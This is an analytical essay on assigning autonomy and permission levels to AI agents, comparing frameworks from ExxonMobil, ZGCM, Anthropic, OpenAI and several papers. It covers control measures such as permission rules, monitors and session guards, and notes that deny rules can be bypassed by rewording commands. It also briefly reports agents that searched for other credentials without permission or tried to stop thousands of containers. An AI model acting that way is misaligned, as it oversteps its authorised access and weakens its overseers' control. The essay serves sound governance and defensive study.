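| 1 | Returns a result when called, such as a label for an image | Performs a bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, while people carry out all actions |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that people define | Carries out a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Turns an open-ended goal into steps and coordinates the tools | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of individual steps |
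| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts an entire operation | Makes decisions under authority that people delegate in advance |

Reviewers first assess capability, which sets an upper limit on permission, so a C4 system can have at most A4. They then ask whether the risk at an allowed level is acceptable, given the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and which safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the organisation should not deploy the application in its current form.

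ExxonMobil has applied this procedure to a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes parts of it to specialised agents. One locates the gaps, another looks for the cause in the job logs, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialised agent at C3 but the combined system at C4 because it can break down a goal and coordinate the steps.

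They nevertheless deployed it at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the same source, introduce unnoticed errors or waste a lot of computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The reviewers were willing to go as high as A3 because people can check the outputs against reliable data and reverse the repairs. They also considered A2 workable, with the system only recommending repairs. The company could move between A2 and A3 without reassessing capability.

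This separation solves a problem in the assisted evaluation, where poor performance lowers the autonomy level. At ExxonMobil, an unreliable agent can have a low capability level without being recorded as having few permissions. The separation also shows when someone has chosen to restrict a capable agent, instead of recording that agent as less advanced.

The allowed level still doesn't specify whether an action needs a person's approval. At A3, an action may go ahead with approval, or without it if people can reverse the action or safeguards limit the damage. On the working scale, the first arrangement is W2 and the second is closer to W3. In the drilling-data system, reading a log and starting a repair job both take place at A3 but may require different things of the supervisor, so she also needs to know which actions will wait for her approval.

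The levels also combine independence with the scope of the work, which grows from a local task at A1 to a workflow at A3 and a whole organisation at A5. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) includes scope in its level names, with "task autonomy" at Level 1, "workflow autonomy" at Level 2 and "research-programme autonomy" at Level 4. An agent that runs tests alone in an isolated environment is hard to place on scales like these because its work is small enough for the lowest levels, but it acts without anyone approving its steps, as agents at the higher levels do.

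The evidence for the ExxonMobil framework consists of two deployments described by the company's own staff. These deployments show that reviewers can use the procedure and reach different answers for different systems. Zheng and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much level assignments vary across applications. Without a comparison of independent reviewers, it is unclear whether another team would also have chosen A3.

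### Why the deployment is a better unit than the agent

The same model can have very different permissions in different products. One company might give it read-only access to summarise internal documents, which would be Level 1 on Gartner's scale. Another might let it merge code and email customers. A single level assigned to the model would be wrong for at least one of these products. Staufer and colleagues note that most chat agents depend on another company's model, so the model's developer often does not decide what the finished product may do.

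The same product can behave differently depending on how people use it. Morris and colleagues rate the pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2 at the "expert" level, but say it may perform only at the "competent" level in practice because many users find it hard to write good prompts. Although this example concerns capability rather than autonomy, it supports assessing a system together with its interface and users.

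A deployment also has someone who can answer for it. According to Zheng and colleagues, an agent's allowed level should not exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. *AI-GRACE* distinguishes between technical support for a deployment, legal and organisational permission, and an accountable person's decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these can replace the others. The maintenance agent's developer might supply good test results, but only the company can decide whether to risk its customers' records.

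The deployment also does well on the test of clear boundaries. A company can list a deployment's accounts, tools and permissions, name its owner, and record when any of these change. This makes the deployment a practical entry in an inventory of agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues, is designed to sort a company's internally built systems by risk, and one entry per system is convenient for that purpose.

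### Six actions in one deployment

The objection to classifying deployments is that one deployment can still cover very different actions. The company's installation of the maintenance agent covers all six, from reading reports to deleting records. If an engineer must approve only the deletions, the installation is roughly at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because she approves selected actions. Under the ExxonMobil framework, it does not meet the conditions for A3 unless the company adds another safeguard, because the apology goes out without approval and nobody can recall it. Rating the installation A4 would suggest that nobody approves individual steps, but the engineer approves the deletions.

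*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar case with real agents, which sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own. The researchers placed all of this at Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). An agent at Level 2 acts alone on well-defined parts of a task, and one at Level 3 can also decide when to return control to a person. The researchers chose Level 2 because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

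The label is useful for describing the agents' abilities, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how much the agents were allowed to do. An agent that can run commands without approval and fails to stop when it should may be more dangerous than one at Level 3. The label also puts managing a file and sending an email at the same level, although their consequences can be very different.

A single level can be based on the most critical work done without supervision. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* assigns such a level to a company's entire information system, an even larger unit than a deployment. Highly critical acts first become possible at Level 4, so an executive can infer from the level how serious an unsupervised mistake could be, but an engineer still has to find out which acts count as highly critical. *AI-GRACE* avoids this problem by keeping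 separate conditions for each action in a mixed workflow.

### When one level fits a deployment

A company can respond to the objection by making the deployment narrower. ExxonMobil's second example is an assistant for engineers who work on oil and gas wells and review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches databases, analyses equipment drawings, calculates equipment sizes and recommends what to do. Zheng and colleagues rate it at C3 but allow it only A2. Engineers make all consequential decisions, because the right answer often depends on their judgement and a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is in a well.

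This deployment does many kinds of work, but it has one level because it cannot act on physical or production systems. Its database searches run without approval, but the worst they can produce is a bad recommendation. Errors in its searches and calculations reach an engineer before anyone acts on them. The deployment is uniform because people have the same role wherever its work could have serious consequences, whatever the topic.

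The level is dependable only if the restriction is technical. If the maintenance agent were instructed not to delete records but still had a password that allowed it to, its deployment would be uniform only as long as it followed the instructions. Removing its write access to the database would be much safer. Any later change to its tools or permissions would call for a new review of the level.

Keeping an agent at one level is easiest at the two ends of the working scale. An agent that can only read and advise is at W1 for everything it does, just as the single-purpose test runner is always at W4. Agents that change live systems are more likely to need a mix of levels, because requiring approval for every action would waste people's time and never requiring it would be reckless.

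The company could divide the maintenance agent into several deployments. One would edit and test code without access to customer data, another would send emails after approval, and a third would delete records after approval. Each deployment could have an accurate level. But the agent that found the duplicate records would have to pass its findings to another agent, and someone would have to coordinate the repair and the clean-up. As the company divides the work further, it benefits less from having a general-purpose agent, and each deployment comes closer to being a single task or workflow.

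ExxonMobil may face the same choice with its well assistant. Zheng and colleagues expect that individual workflows could move up to A3 as the tools for checking their results improve. If only some workflows move up, the deployment will contain both A2 and A3 work, and levels will have to be assigned to a unit smaller than the deployment.

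## Levels attached to tasks and workflows

Workflows and tasks are smaller units than a deployment. In the running example, repairing the login is one task within the fault-handling workflow.

Companies usually have names for their workflows already, and often a manager responsible for each one. But a single level for a workflow is accurate only if people have the same role in all of its tasks, which is plausible for a short routine such as resetting a password. Fault handling includes all six actions in the example, so a single level for it would be no more accurate than one for the whole deployment.

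### The case for tasks

People tend to give agents tasks rather than individual actions. An engineer, for example, asks an agent to fix the login without listing the files to edit. Companies that build Claude into their own software seem to do much the same. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), 77% of their usage involved automation, often including "full task delegation". Anthropic calculated the figure from its own traffic, which shows what businesses asked Claude to do but not which actions they let it take without approval.

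People also judge success by the task. An engineer fixing a login problem can rarely tell whether one changed line of code is right until she knows whether customers can log in.

Reliability also varies between tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026), which covers conversations with Claude from November 2025, separately measures how complex a task is, how much autonomy the user gives Claude and whether Claude succeeds. Claude supplied these measures by answering questions about anonymised transcripts. Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer. A company might therefore let an agent do a ten-minute repair alone but supervise a two-day one, even if a mistake would do the same harm in both.

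### Eleven kinds of work in one project

Some of the most detailed evidence on how agents' autonomy differs between tasks comes from *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by the ZGCM Team at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The team built a compact language model and used AI agents at every stage, from cleaning the data to deploying the finished model. Nine core contributors each rated the agents' autonomy in 11 categories of work.

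Their scale has five levels:

- L1: people direct and carry out the work, and AI helps with individual steps.
- L2: AI carries out procedures that people have specified.
- L3: AI adapts and manages routine work, but a person must approve consequential decisions.
- L4: AI plans, acts and tries again within objectives and limits that people set.
- L5: AI also identifies the research objectives.

The team wrote separate criteria for each category. In deployment, for example, an L3 agent manages a staged release but needs approval for the full one, while an L4 agent can deploy, scale and roll back within authorised limits. The team then agreed on one level per category, informed by the ratings.

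| Category | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Deployment engineering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Operator design (low-level computing routines) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Resource platform management | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
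| Synthetic data generation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
| Data cleaning | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Training and inference framework design | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Model architecture design | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |

The agreed levels range from L2 to L4, so the team concludes that describing autonomy per task is better than giving the whole workflow one level. The ratings support this fairly well. Nobody rated the design of the model's architecture or learning algorithm above L3, or experimentation below L3.

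The level of any one category is much less certain. The team agreed on L3 for data acquisition, although six contributors had chosen L4, three had chosen L1 or L2, and none had chosen L3. They may have been thinking of different parts of the category. At L1, a person picks the sources and AI helps with download scripts, while at L4 an agent finds and assesses sources itself. The team warns that autonomy in a narrow subtask does not amount to autonomy across the category. Most contributors also chose L4 for model evaluation, operator design and resource management, but all three ended up at L3.

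The team was also rating its own project, and its report presents the use of agents as one of the project's achievements. The team describes the ratings as judgements, not standardised measurements. Outside raters with access to the agents' logs might have ranked the categories in the same order but placed each one a level lower.

L3, like ExxonMobil's A3, covers work at both W2 and W3, so a supervisor also needs the category's criteria to know which decisions require her approval.

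### Counting the steps in a task

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* treats autonomy as a function of task complexity. An agent may be able to write a simple sorting program alone but only help prepare a whole lecture on algorithms, so the researchers ask how large a task the agent can finish reliably.

The researchers start from records of agents' runs on existing benchmarks, which are long lists of small operations such as mouse clicks. An automatic procedure groups the operations into steps that each have a goal, then groups those steps into larger ones until it has a hierarchy for the whole run. For example, some clicks form the step "Adjust title fonts and sizes", which is part of the larger step "Edit layout and theme". The researchers count a step of any size as a task and measure its complexity by the number of smallest steps it contains.

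They then calculate the agent's success rate SR(k) on all tasks of complexity k, and choose a threshold H, such as 80%. The agent's autonomy level is

Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }.

An agent that completes 90% of its three-step tasks, 82% of its four-step tasks and 70% of its five-step tasks would be at level 4. Counting steps has an advantage over counting clicks, because one agent may need many more clicks than another for the same work. The researchers also prefer counting steps to measuring how long a person would take, since that time depends on the person's skill.

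Success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering, one of the fields where agents did best. The benchmarks contained few tasks of more than six steps outside computing, business and office work, so the study provides little evidence about longer tasks in other fields. Agents did well on self-contained mental work and on producing output, but had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly in simpler tasks.

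That last result is a problem for the formula, which uses only the highest complexity at which the agent passes. An agent that succeeds on 85% of its five-step tasks but only 60% of its two-step tasks would still be at level 5. A manager might then let it do short tasks alone because they look easier, even though it fails them more often.

The researchers checked their measure by asking a language model to compare sampled tasks from neighbouring levels. The model rated the higher-level task as more complex 82.6% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that complexity rises with level on average, but it is too weak to settle whether a particular task belongs at level 4 or 5. The measure also leaves out how much a task's steps depend on each other and whether conditions change during the work.

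Complexity measured in steps also leaves out consequences. Deleting the customer records might take a single step and so rank at the lowest complexity, while a harmless report with eight sections could rank far higher. Step counts can help a company decide how much work to hand over at once, but they are a poor guide to which work needs approval.

### The share of work that Claude leads

A company can also divide its work into items, give each a level and report how much of the work is at each level. Anthropic does this for its own AI research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), and calls the measure the R&D Automation Index.

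*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, rates AI's role in a task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it "collaborates" by doing large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, it does the task with little or no human involvement.

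Anthropic prefixes these numbers with AL. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). None of the work was at AL5 and more than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3, where a person still directs the work closely.

AL4 involves more human approval than the ZGCM team's L4. At AL4 a person approves the output. On the ZGCM scale, a person must approve consequential decisions at L3 but only sets objectives and limits at L4. If Anthropic's staff approve every result before using it, much of the work that Claude "leads" could be at W2 on the working scale. A reader who compared the two organisations by level number would probably overestimate how much Anthropic leaves to Claude.

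Anthropic identified its items of work from internal records, including Slack messages and other documentation. One advantage is that the items are work people actually did, rather than benchmark tasks. But a decision two researchers made over lunch may leave no record, and people likely still lead this kind of work.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. It might overstate that contribution or miss corrections that people made outside the written record. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

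Outsiders have a limited view of the evidence. METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for a related assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot retrace much of METR's reasoning.

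A percentage also depends on how the company divides work into items. Suppose a team records ten equal items and AI leads two of them, or 20%. If someone splits each of those two into three smaller items, AI leads six of 14, or 43%, although nobody has changed how they work. Weighting each item by the time it takes would avoid that jump, but someone would have to estimate the time.

The rise from under 1% to 26% is better evidence than the 26% alone, because a consistent method would have the same bias in both months. But the items must also stay about the same size. If staff begin to hand over week-long projects instead of single scripts, each new item represents much more work than an old one.

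### How large is a task?

Tasks have no fixed size. The task "fix the login bug" contains three of the actions in the running example: editing code on a branch (b), running tests (c) and merging the change (d). Suppose the company lets the agent edit and test alone (W4), requires an engineer's approval for the merge (W2), and gives any task the level of its most restricted part. The whole bug fix is then classified as W2.

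| How the company divides the work | Levels | Share of tasks at W4 |
|---|---|---|
| One task: fix the login bug | W2 | 0% |
| Two tasks: prepare a fix (b and c), release it (d) | W4, W2 | 50% |
| Three tasks: edit (b), test (c), merge (d) | W4, W4, W2 | 67% |

The agent has the same permissions in every row. A company can report the first row to seem cautious or the third to impress investors. If the company instead gave a task the level of its most autonomous part, the first row would become W4 and the share would be 100%.

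Splitting tasks can also make an agent look more reliable. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent. It completes a six-step task about 74% of the time, which is below a threshold of 80%. If the same work is divided into two three-step tasks, the agent passes the threshold on each because it completes each about 86% of the time, but its chance of completing both is still about 74%.

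*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* recommends this kind of division when a task is too complex for the agent. For example, a user who cannot rely on the agent to implement a whole learning algorithm could assign it smaller pieces of the program one at a time. The advice is sound if she checks each piece and corrects any errors before the agent continues. Without those checks, dividing the task could improve the labels without making the finished program more reliable.

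Task boundaries matter even more when they determine what an agent may do. The maintenance agent believes the duplicate customer records are part of the login fault. If the company has authorised it to "fix the login bug" within preset limits (W3), and no limit mentions customer records, the agent could treat the deletion (f) as part of the repair. The engineer might consider it a separate task that she never assigned, and the level cannot resolve that disagreement.

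Open-ended instructions make this more likely. If the engineer says "make sure customers can log in and are happy", the agent may decide to write apologies, offer refunds or change how the company stores its accounts. Nobody could have assigned levels to those tasks beforehand, because they did not exist until the agent planned them. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals may change during a project and that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing.

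A list of levels per task gets harder to maintain as agents become more autonomous and choose more of their own tasks, and these are the agents whose limits matter most. At the top of the ZGCM scale, an agent identifies the objectives itself. Anthropic's AL5 would likewise require an AI system to find a problem and decide what work is needed.

### Catalogues, completion tests and defaults

A company can define its tasks in advance by writing a catalogue. Epoch AI has drafted one for AI research, with more than 60 tasks in six categories. Existing lists were too broad for its purpose. For example, one task listed for computer scientists in the US government's database of occupations is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe most of the job. Epoch AI's tasks are more specific, such as monitoring training runs and catching problems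 as they arise.

Epoch AI also limits the size of tasks by splitting any whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times. A company could adapt this rule by splitting a task wherever it wants the human's role to change. "Fix the login bug" would then be split before the merge, which the engineer must approve. The levels would be accurate, but the boundaries between tasks would depend on the agent's permissions. If the company later stopped requiring approval for merges, the two tasks would become one again, and last year's figures would no longer be comparable with new ones. A fixed catalogue of tasks is better for tracking trends, even if some of its levels become less accurate.

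Catalogues take work to maintain. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, asks readers to report missing tasks and expects to rate the list again as AI improves. It points out that future AI systems might do research in ways that do not resemble human work, so a list of human tasks would miss much of what they do. For a general-purpose agent, the catalogue would have to cover every department that uses it, and each time an entry is split, the list becomes longer and harder to use.

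Completion tests are another way to set a task's boundaries. The company could define the repair as finished when the automated tests pass and a sample of affected customers can log in. Two engineers would probably agree on when that happened, and the agent would have less reason to continue into other work.

But a completion test checks only the result. The login might work even if the agent deleted the wrong records. The company would need to add conditions about what must stay unchanged, and it can only list the kinds of damage it has thought of. Some work, such as apologizing to an angry customer, also has no agreed test. Lee notes that people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well.

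Benchmarks suggest that clear tests are more common for some kinds of work than others. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* estimates that 88% of management work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples it analysed involve management. The researchers attribute such gaps partly to a preference for tasks with clear instructions and easily verified results. A company that relied on completion tests would probably have precise boundaries for its programming tasks and vague ones for much of its management work.

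A default level covers any task the catalogue leaves out. The company might put every unlisted task at W2, so that the agent has to ask before it acts. This is the most practical protection against tasks that the agent invents, because nobody has to predict them. But reviewing the requests takes time, and general-purpose agents do so much unlisted work that the engineer may get too many to review properly. She can reduce the number by adding each harmless task to the catalogue, but then she has to maintain a longer list.

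The default also works only if the agent, or software monitoring it, recognises that a task is unlisted, which is difficult during a run. The maintenance agent would not ask about the deletion if it treated the clean-up as part of the repair. A rule covering every command that deletes live data would stop the agent however it classified the task. Anthropic's internal controls also operate below the level of the task. Its index rates items of work, but an automated monitor checks every action by its research and engineering agents before the action takes effect. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions in August 2026.

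## Levels attached to tools and single actions

Coding agents already have permission rules that do not depend on where one task ends and the next begins. Their developers attach most of these rules to tools and add exceptions for particular actions.

### Permission rules for each tool

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes it wait for a person's approval, and a deny rule stops it from using the tool. By default, Anthropic requires approval for shell commands (instructions typed at a command line) and for changes to files. If a user chooses to skip future prompts, that choice is permanent within the project for a shell command but lasts only until the session ends for file changes.

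When more than one rule matches a request, Anthropic's Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow permission therefore cannot override a broad ban. If a company banned all commands for its cloud provider, the agent could not list the files stored there, even if an engineer had specifically allowed that command.

The software around the model enforces these rules. An instruction not to delete anything may affect what Claude tries to do, but it doesn't change which actions Claude Code allows.

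OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the documentation for Codex, describes a similar system. Each rule assigns "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden" to commands that run outside the sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a command can affect. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. On the working scale, "prompt" and "ask" both correspond to W2, and "allow" corresponds to W3 or W4, depending on whether anyone supervises.

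### Why the tool is too coarse

One level can be accurate for a tool if all its uses are alike, as with a tool that only runs isolated tests. The maintenance agent, however, uses its command line to edit code (b), run tests (c) and delete customer records (f). If the company allows the command line, the agent can delete records without approval, but if the company requires approval, the engineer has to confirm every test run. Denying the tool would protect the records but leave the agent unable to repair the login.

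Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let users write rules for particular commands. By default, Claude Code runs read-only commands, such as those that list or search files, without a prompt. But it needs approval to run the search command "find" with the option that deletes every file it finds. A company can also write its own program to approve requests automatically, but that program cannot approve deleting a critical location such as the user's home folder. These exceptions depend on what a command does rather than which tool runs it.

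A single line of text can also contain several actions. OpenAI gives the example of a line that first prepares some files for saving and then deletes everything on the disk. Someone who allowed the first command would not want that permission to cover the second. Codex and Claude Code therefore split simple chains of commands and check each part. But if a script contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as one request.

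The text of a command doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's details "fragile". For instance, a rule for downloads from GitHub fails to match a download if the agent puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable. Anthropic also warns that a deny rule for a program covers the usual way of running it but "isn't a security boundary around the program".

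Many users write very broad rules to avoid the trouble of writing precise ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. According to Anthropic, rules that allow any command account for 5%, and rules that allow everything run through a programming language such as Python account for another 43%. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, since a Python script can delete a database as easily as a shell command can.

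The company could put the limits in the tool instead. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls this "tool fencing". A fenced tool rejects any request outside its permitted targets or values. The company could replace the command line with a separate tool for each kind of action. Each tool could then have an accurate level, but the agent would lose other commands that a repair might need.

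Even a narrow tool can have very different effects on different targets. Anthropic points out that sending code to a repository is routine if the repository belongs to the team and a leak if it is public. The level has to account for both the operation and its target.

### Consequence and reversibility

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) assigns levels to single actions in software security. Two of the properties it uses are consequence (how severe the harm is if the action is wrong) and reversibility (whether and how quickly someone can undo the action). Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost".

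Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much harm it does. Sending a misspelled apology is irreversible but does little harm, while a faulty change to the login code is reversible but may lock out every customer.

Safin and Balta emphasise that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who authorises it. They use separate scales for autonomy and "agency", by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect. The top two levels of agency differ in how hard a change is to undo. Drafts and pending records are at Level 4, while payments and final submissions are at Level 5. If the engineer has to approve the deletion of customer records, a wrong deletion may be less likely, but the deleted records are no easier to recover.

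To make the action itself reversible, the company has to change how the action works. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent writes to a draft or pending layer and the change becomes final only later. The maintenance agent could mark records as deleted and hide them for 30 days, or hold an email in a queue for ten minutes. The final erasure would then be a separate action with its own level.

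Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter standard. They count an action as exactly reversible only if it meets three conditions:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup of the customer records meets the first condition. If only the database administrator can restore the backup, it fails the second condition for the agent and perhaps for the engineer too. The merge into the login code probably fails the third condition as soon as a customer tries to log in.

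Researchers differ on whether sending a message is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi put the delivery of a message to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete a stored copy. Safin and Balta treat email as reversible in one of their examples, where an agent forwards incoming documents to the responsible department. The recipients in that example can notice a misdirected document and correct the mistake. The maintenance agent's apology goes to a customer, so Waghmare and Sufi's classification fits it better.

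### Five properties and a maximum level

Ghanem combines consequence (C) and reversibility (R) with three further properties.

- Time-criticality (T) is high when someone must decide faster than a competent person can review the action.
- Verifiability (V) is high when an independent check exists for whatever could go wrong. Ghanem prefers checks that follow fixed rules, such as automated tests or mathematical proofs.
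- Adversarial exposure (A) is high when an attacker could influence the information the agent acts on, or when the action changes the AI system itself, such as its training data or the checks on its work.

A second AI model does not automatically make an action verifiable, because it may have the same blind spots as the first. Ghanem measures this with the ratio

ρ = P(escape) / [P(flaw) × P(miss)].

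P(flaw) is how often the first model makes an error, P(miss) is how often the checker overlooks errors from other sources, and P(escape) is how often the first model makes an error that the checker then overlooks. Suppose the first model writes faulty code 10% of the time and the checker misses 20% of faults from other sources. If the two fail independently, 2% of the first model's work will be faulty and pass the check. If the real figure is 4%, ρ is 2, and the checker is worse at finding this model's errors than errors from other sources. A checker should raise V only if its ρ is close to 1.

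The five properties determine the highest level an action may have.

| Maximum level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4: full autonomy | R high, C low, V high and A low |
| L3: bounded autonomy | R or V high, and T high; or all the L4 conditions except one |
| L2: approved autonomy | C high or R low, and T low |
| L1: advisory | V low, and C or A high |

At L0, a person performs the action. People always decide whether to change the requirements or the agent's preset limits, accept the remaining risk, retrain or replace a model, disable a control, or sign off an incident. For example, the maintenance agent could not remove the rule that protects customer records.

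Ghanem's levels L0 to L4 correspond closely to W0 to W4, but his L2 is more demanding than W2. It requires the person who approves an action to form her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that she doesn't simply adopt the agent's view.

Ghanem proposes the rule and reports no new experiment. He lets each organisation decide where "low" ends and "high" begins, so two companies could follow the rule correctly and still give the same action different levels.

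### The six actions under the rule

The maintenance agent's levels depend on facts the example has not yet specified. Suppose the company's own software writes the error reports, and they contain no text from customers. The agent's account can read them but change nothing. The tests cover the login code well. The apology goes to one customer and uses facts from the company's record of the fault. No backup of the customer records exists, and no automatic check can tell a duplicate from a genuine record. Customers are waiting, but an engineer has time to review each step.

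| Action | C | R | V | A | T | Conditions met | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read error reports | Low | High | High | Low | Low | L4 | W4 |
| (b) Edit a branch | Low | High | Low | Low | Low | L3 | W3 |
| (c) Run isolated tests | Low | High | High | Low | Low | L4 | W4 |
| (d) Merge login code | High | High | High | Low | Low | L2 and L3 | W2 |
| (e) Email an apology | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | L2 | W2 |
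| (f) Delete customer records | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | L1 and L2 | W1 |

Verifiability is low for (b) because no tests have run on the edit yet, but the engineer can discard the branch, so the agent may still work within preset limits. For (f), the agent may list the records it considers duplicates, but a person has to make the decision and delete them.

Small changes to these assumptions can change the level. If the error reports include text that customers typed, an attacker could hide instructions in that text, and (a) drops to W3. The apology drops to W1 if the agent writes it in reply to a customer's message, because the customer can then influence what the agent sees.

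Under the rule, a tested backup would make the deletion reversible, but (f) would stay at W1 because its consequence would still be high and its verifiability low. An independent check that two records belong to the same customer would raise (f) to W2, even without a backup. The company could argue that a backup also reduces the consequence, but it would have to explain what happens to customers while the records are missing.

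### Checking all 32 combinations

Each of the five properties can be high or low, so the rule has to cover 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking the conditions against each one gives the following result.

| Conditions met | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| One level only | 20 |
| L1 and L2 | 5 |
| L1 and L3 | 3 |
| L2 and L3 | 2 |
| L3 and L4 | 1 |
| No level | 1 |

Ten combinations meet the conditions for two of the levels L1, L2 and L3, and Ghanem does not state which level applies. His example suggests that the lower one does. He allows at most L2 for merging code that affects how users log in, although that action also meets the conditions for L3 on the assumptions above.

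The example is not conclusive. Ghanem notes elsewhere that automatic code analysis misses errors in the logic that decides who may do what. If this makes verifiability low for login code, the merge meets the conditions for both L1 and L2, and he chose L2, the higher level. A better reason for choosing the lower level is that the rule sets a maximum. If the higher level applied, the conditions for L1 would decide only four combinations instead of 12, and the agent could delete the customer records after a quick approval.

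An action that meets every condition for L4 and is also urgent fits both L3 and L4, and it should get the higher level. Choosing L3 would mean that an isolated test needs more supervision just because it is urgent. A company should therefore check the L4 conditions first and choose the lower level only when an action fits more than one of the other three levels.

No level covers the combination of low consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure with high time-criticality. The apology email would fall into this gap if it had to go out within seconds. In his discussion, Ghanem allows only L3 or no automation when there is no time for review. L3 is for reversible actions, so the agent should not send the email.

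The same discussion reveals a more serious problem, because the rule contradicts Ghanem's definition of L3 as autonomy within limits that contain only reversible actions. The rule assigns L3 to all four combinations that are urgent, irreversible and verifiable, however severe the consequences or the exposure to attackers. For example, an independent check for duplicates would put the deletion at L2, but declaring it urgent would raise it to L3. A company that adopts the rule should require high reversibility for every urgent action at L3. Otherwise, an agent or a hurried employee could obtain more autonomy by calling the work an emergency.

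### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Actions that are acceptable one at a time can do harm together. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that could not log in to a service partway through a task. It searched settings and configuration files for other credentials without asking for permission. Each search only read text, and (a) shows that reading may be at W4. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes in about two thousand containers, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, though doing so in one container might have been routine maintenance.

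A company can respond by setting a budget for each type of action, such as letting the agent send up to five emails a day without supervision and requiring approval for any more. The right number is difficult to set because two contradictory apologies may do more harm than a hundred password-reset emails.

*POLAR* proposes a more detailed calculation. In *POLAR* (2026), each action has a score φ between 0 and 1 for how far the agent could undo or make up for it. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight w. An action that someone can only compensate for scores

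φ = w × (1 − loss).

If w is 1 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.9. Actions with irreversible effects, or with side effects outside the system, score 0. The system then evaluates the cumulative loss of a whole sequence of actions, so several tolerable losses can add up to an unacceptable one.

The danger of some action sequences depends more on their order than on the number of actions. An agent that reads customer records and then contacts an outside website could leak the records, but not if it contacts the website first. Waghmare and Sufi built a "session guard" for this case. Once the agent has read data, the guard assigns the strictest class to any action that could send data outside, unless the company has already approved every destination.

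The researchers tested the guard on records of 2,158 earlier runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the test showed where the guard would have asked for approval but not what a person would have answered. In 29 successful attacks, the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, while a simple rule that required approval for changes but not for reading would have asked in 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

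All 11 additional cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The researchers also left out 18 successful attacks because they could not tell which action was responsible. The result supports tracking what an agent has read, but it doesn't show that the guard would stop every attack.

Budgets and guards make an action's level depend on earlier actions. The action is still the unit of classification, but a fixed list of actions and levels is no longer enough to determine the level.

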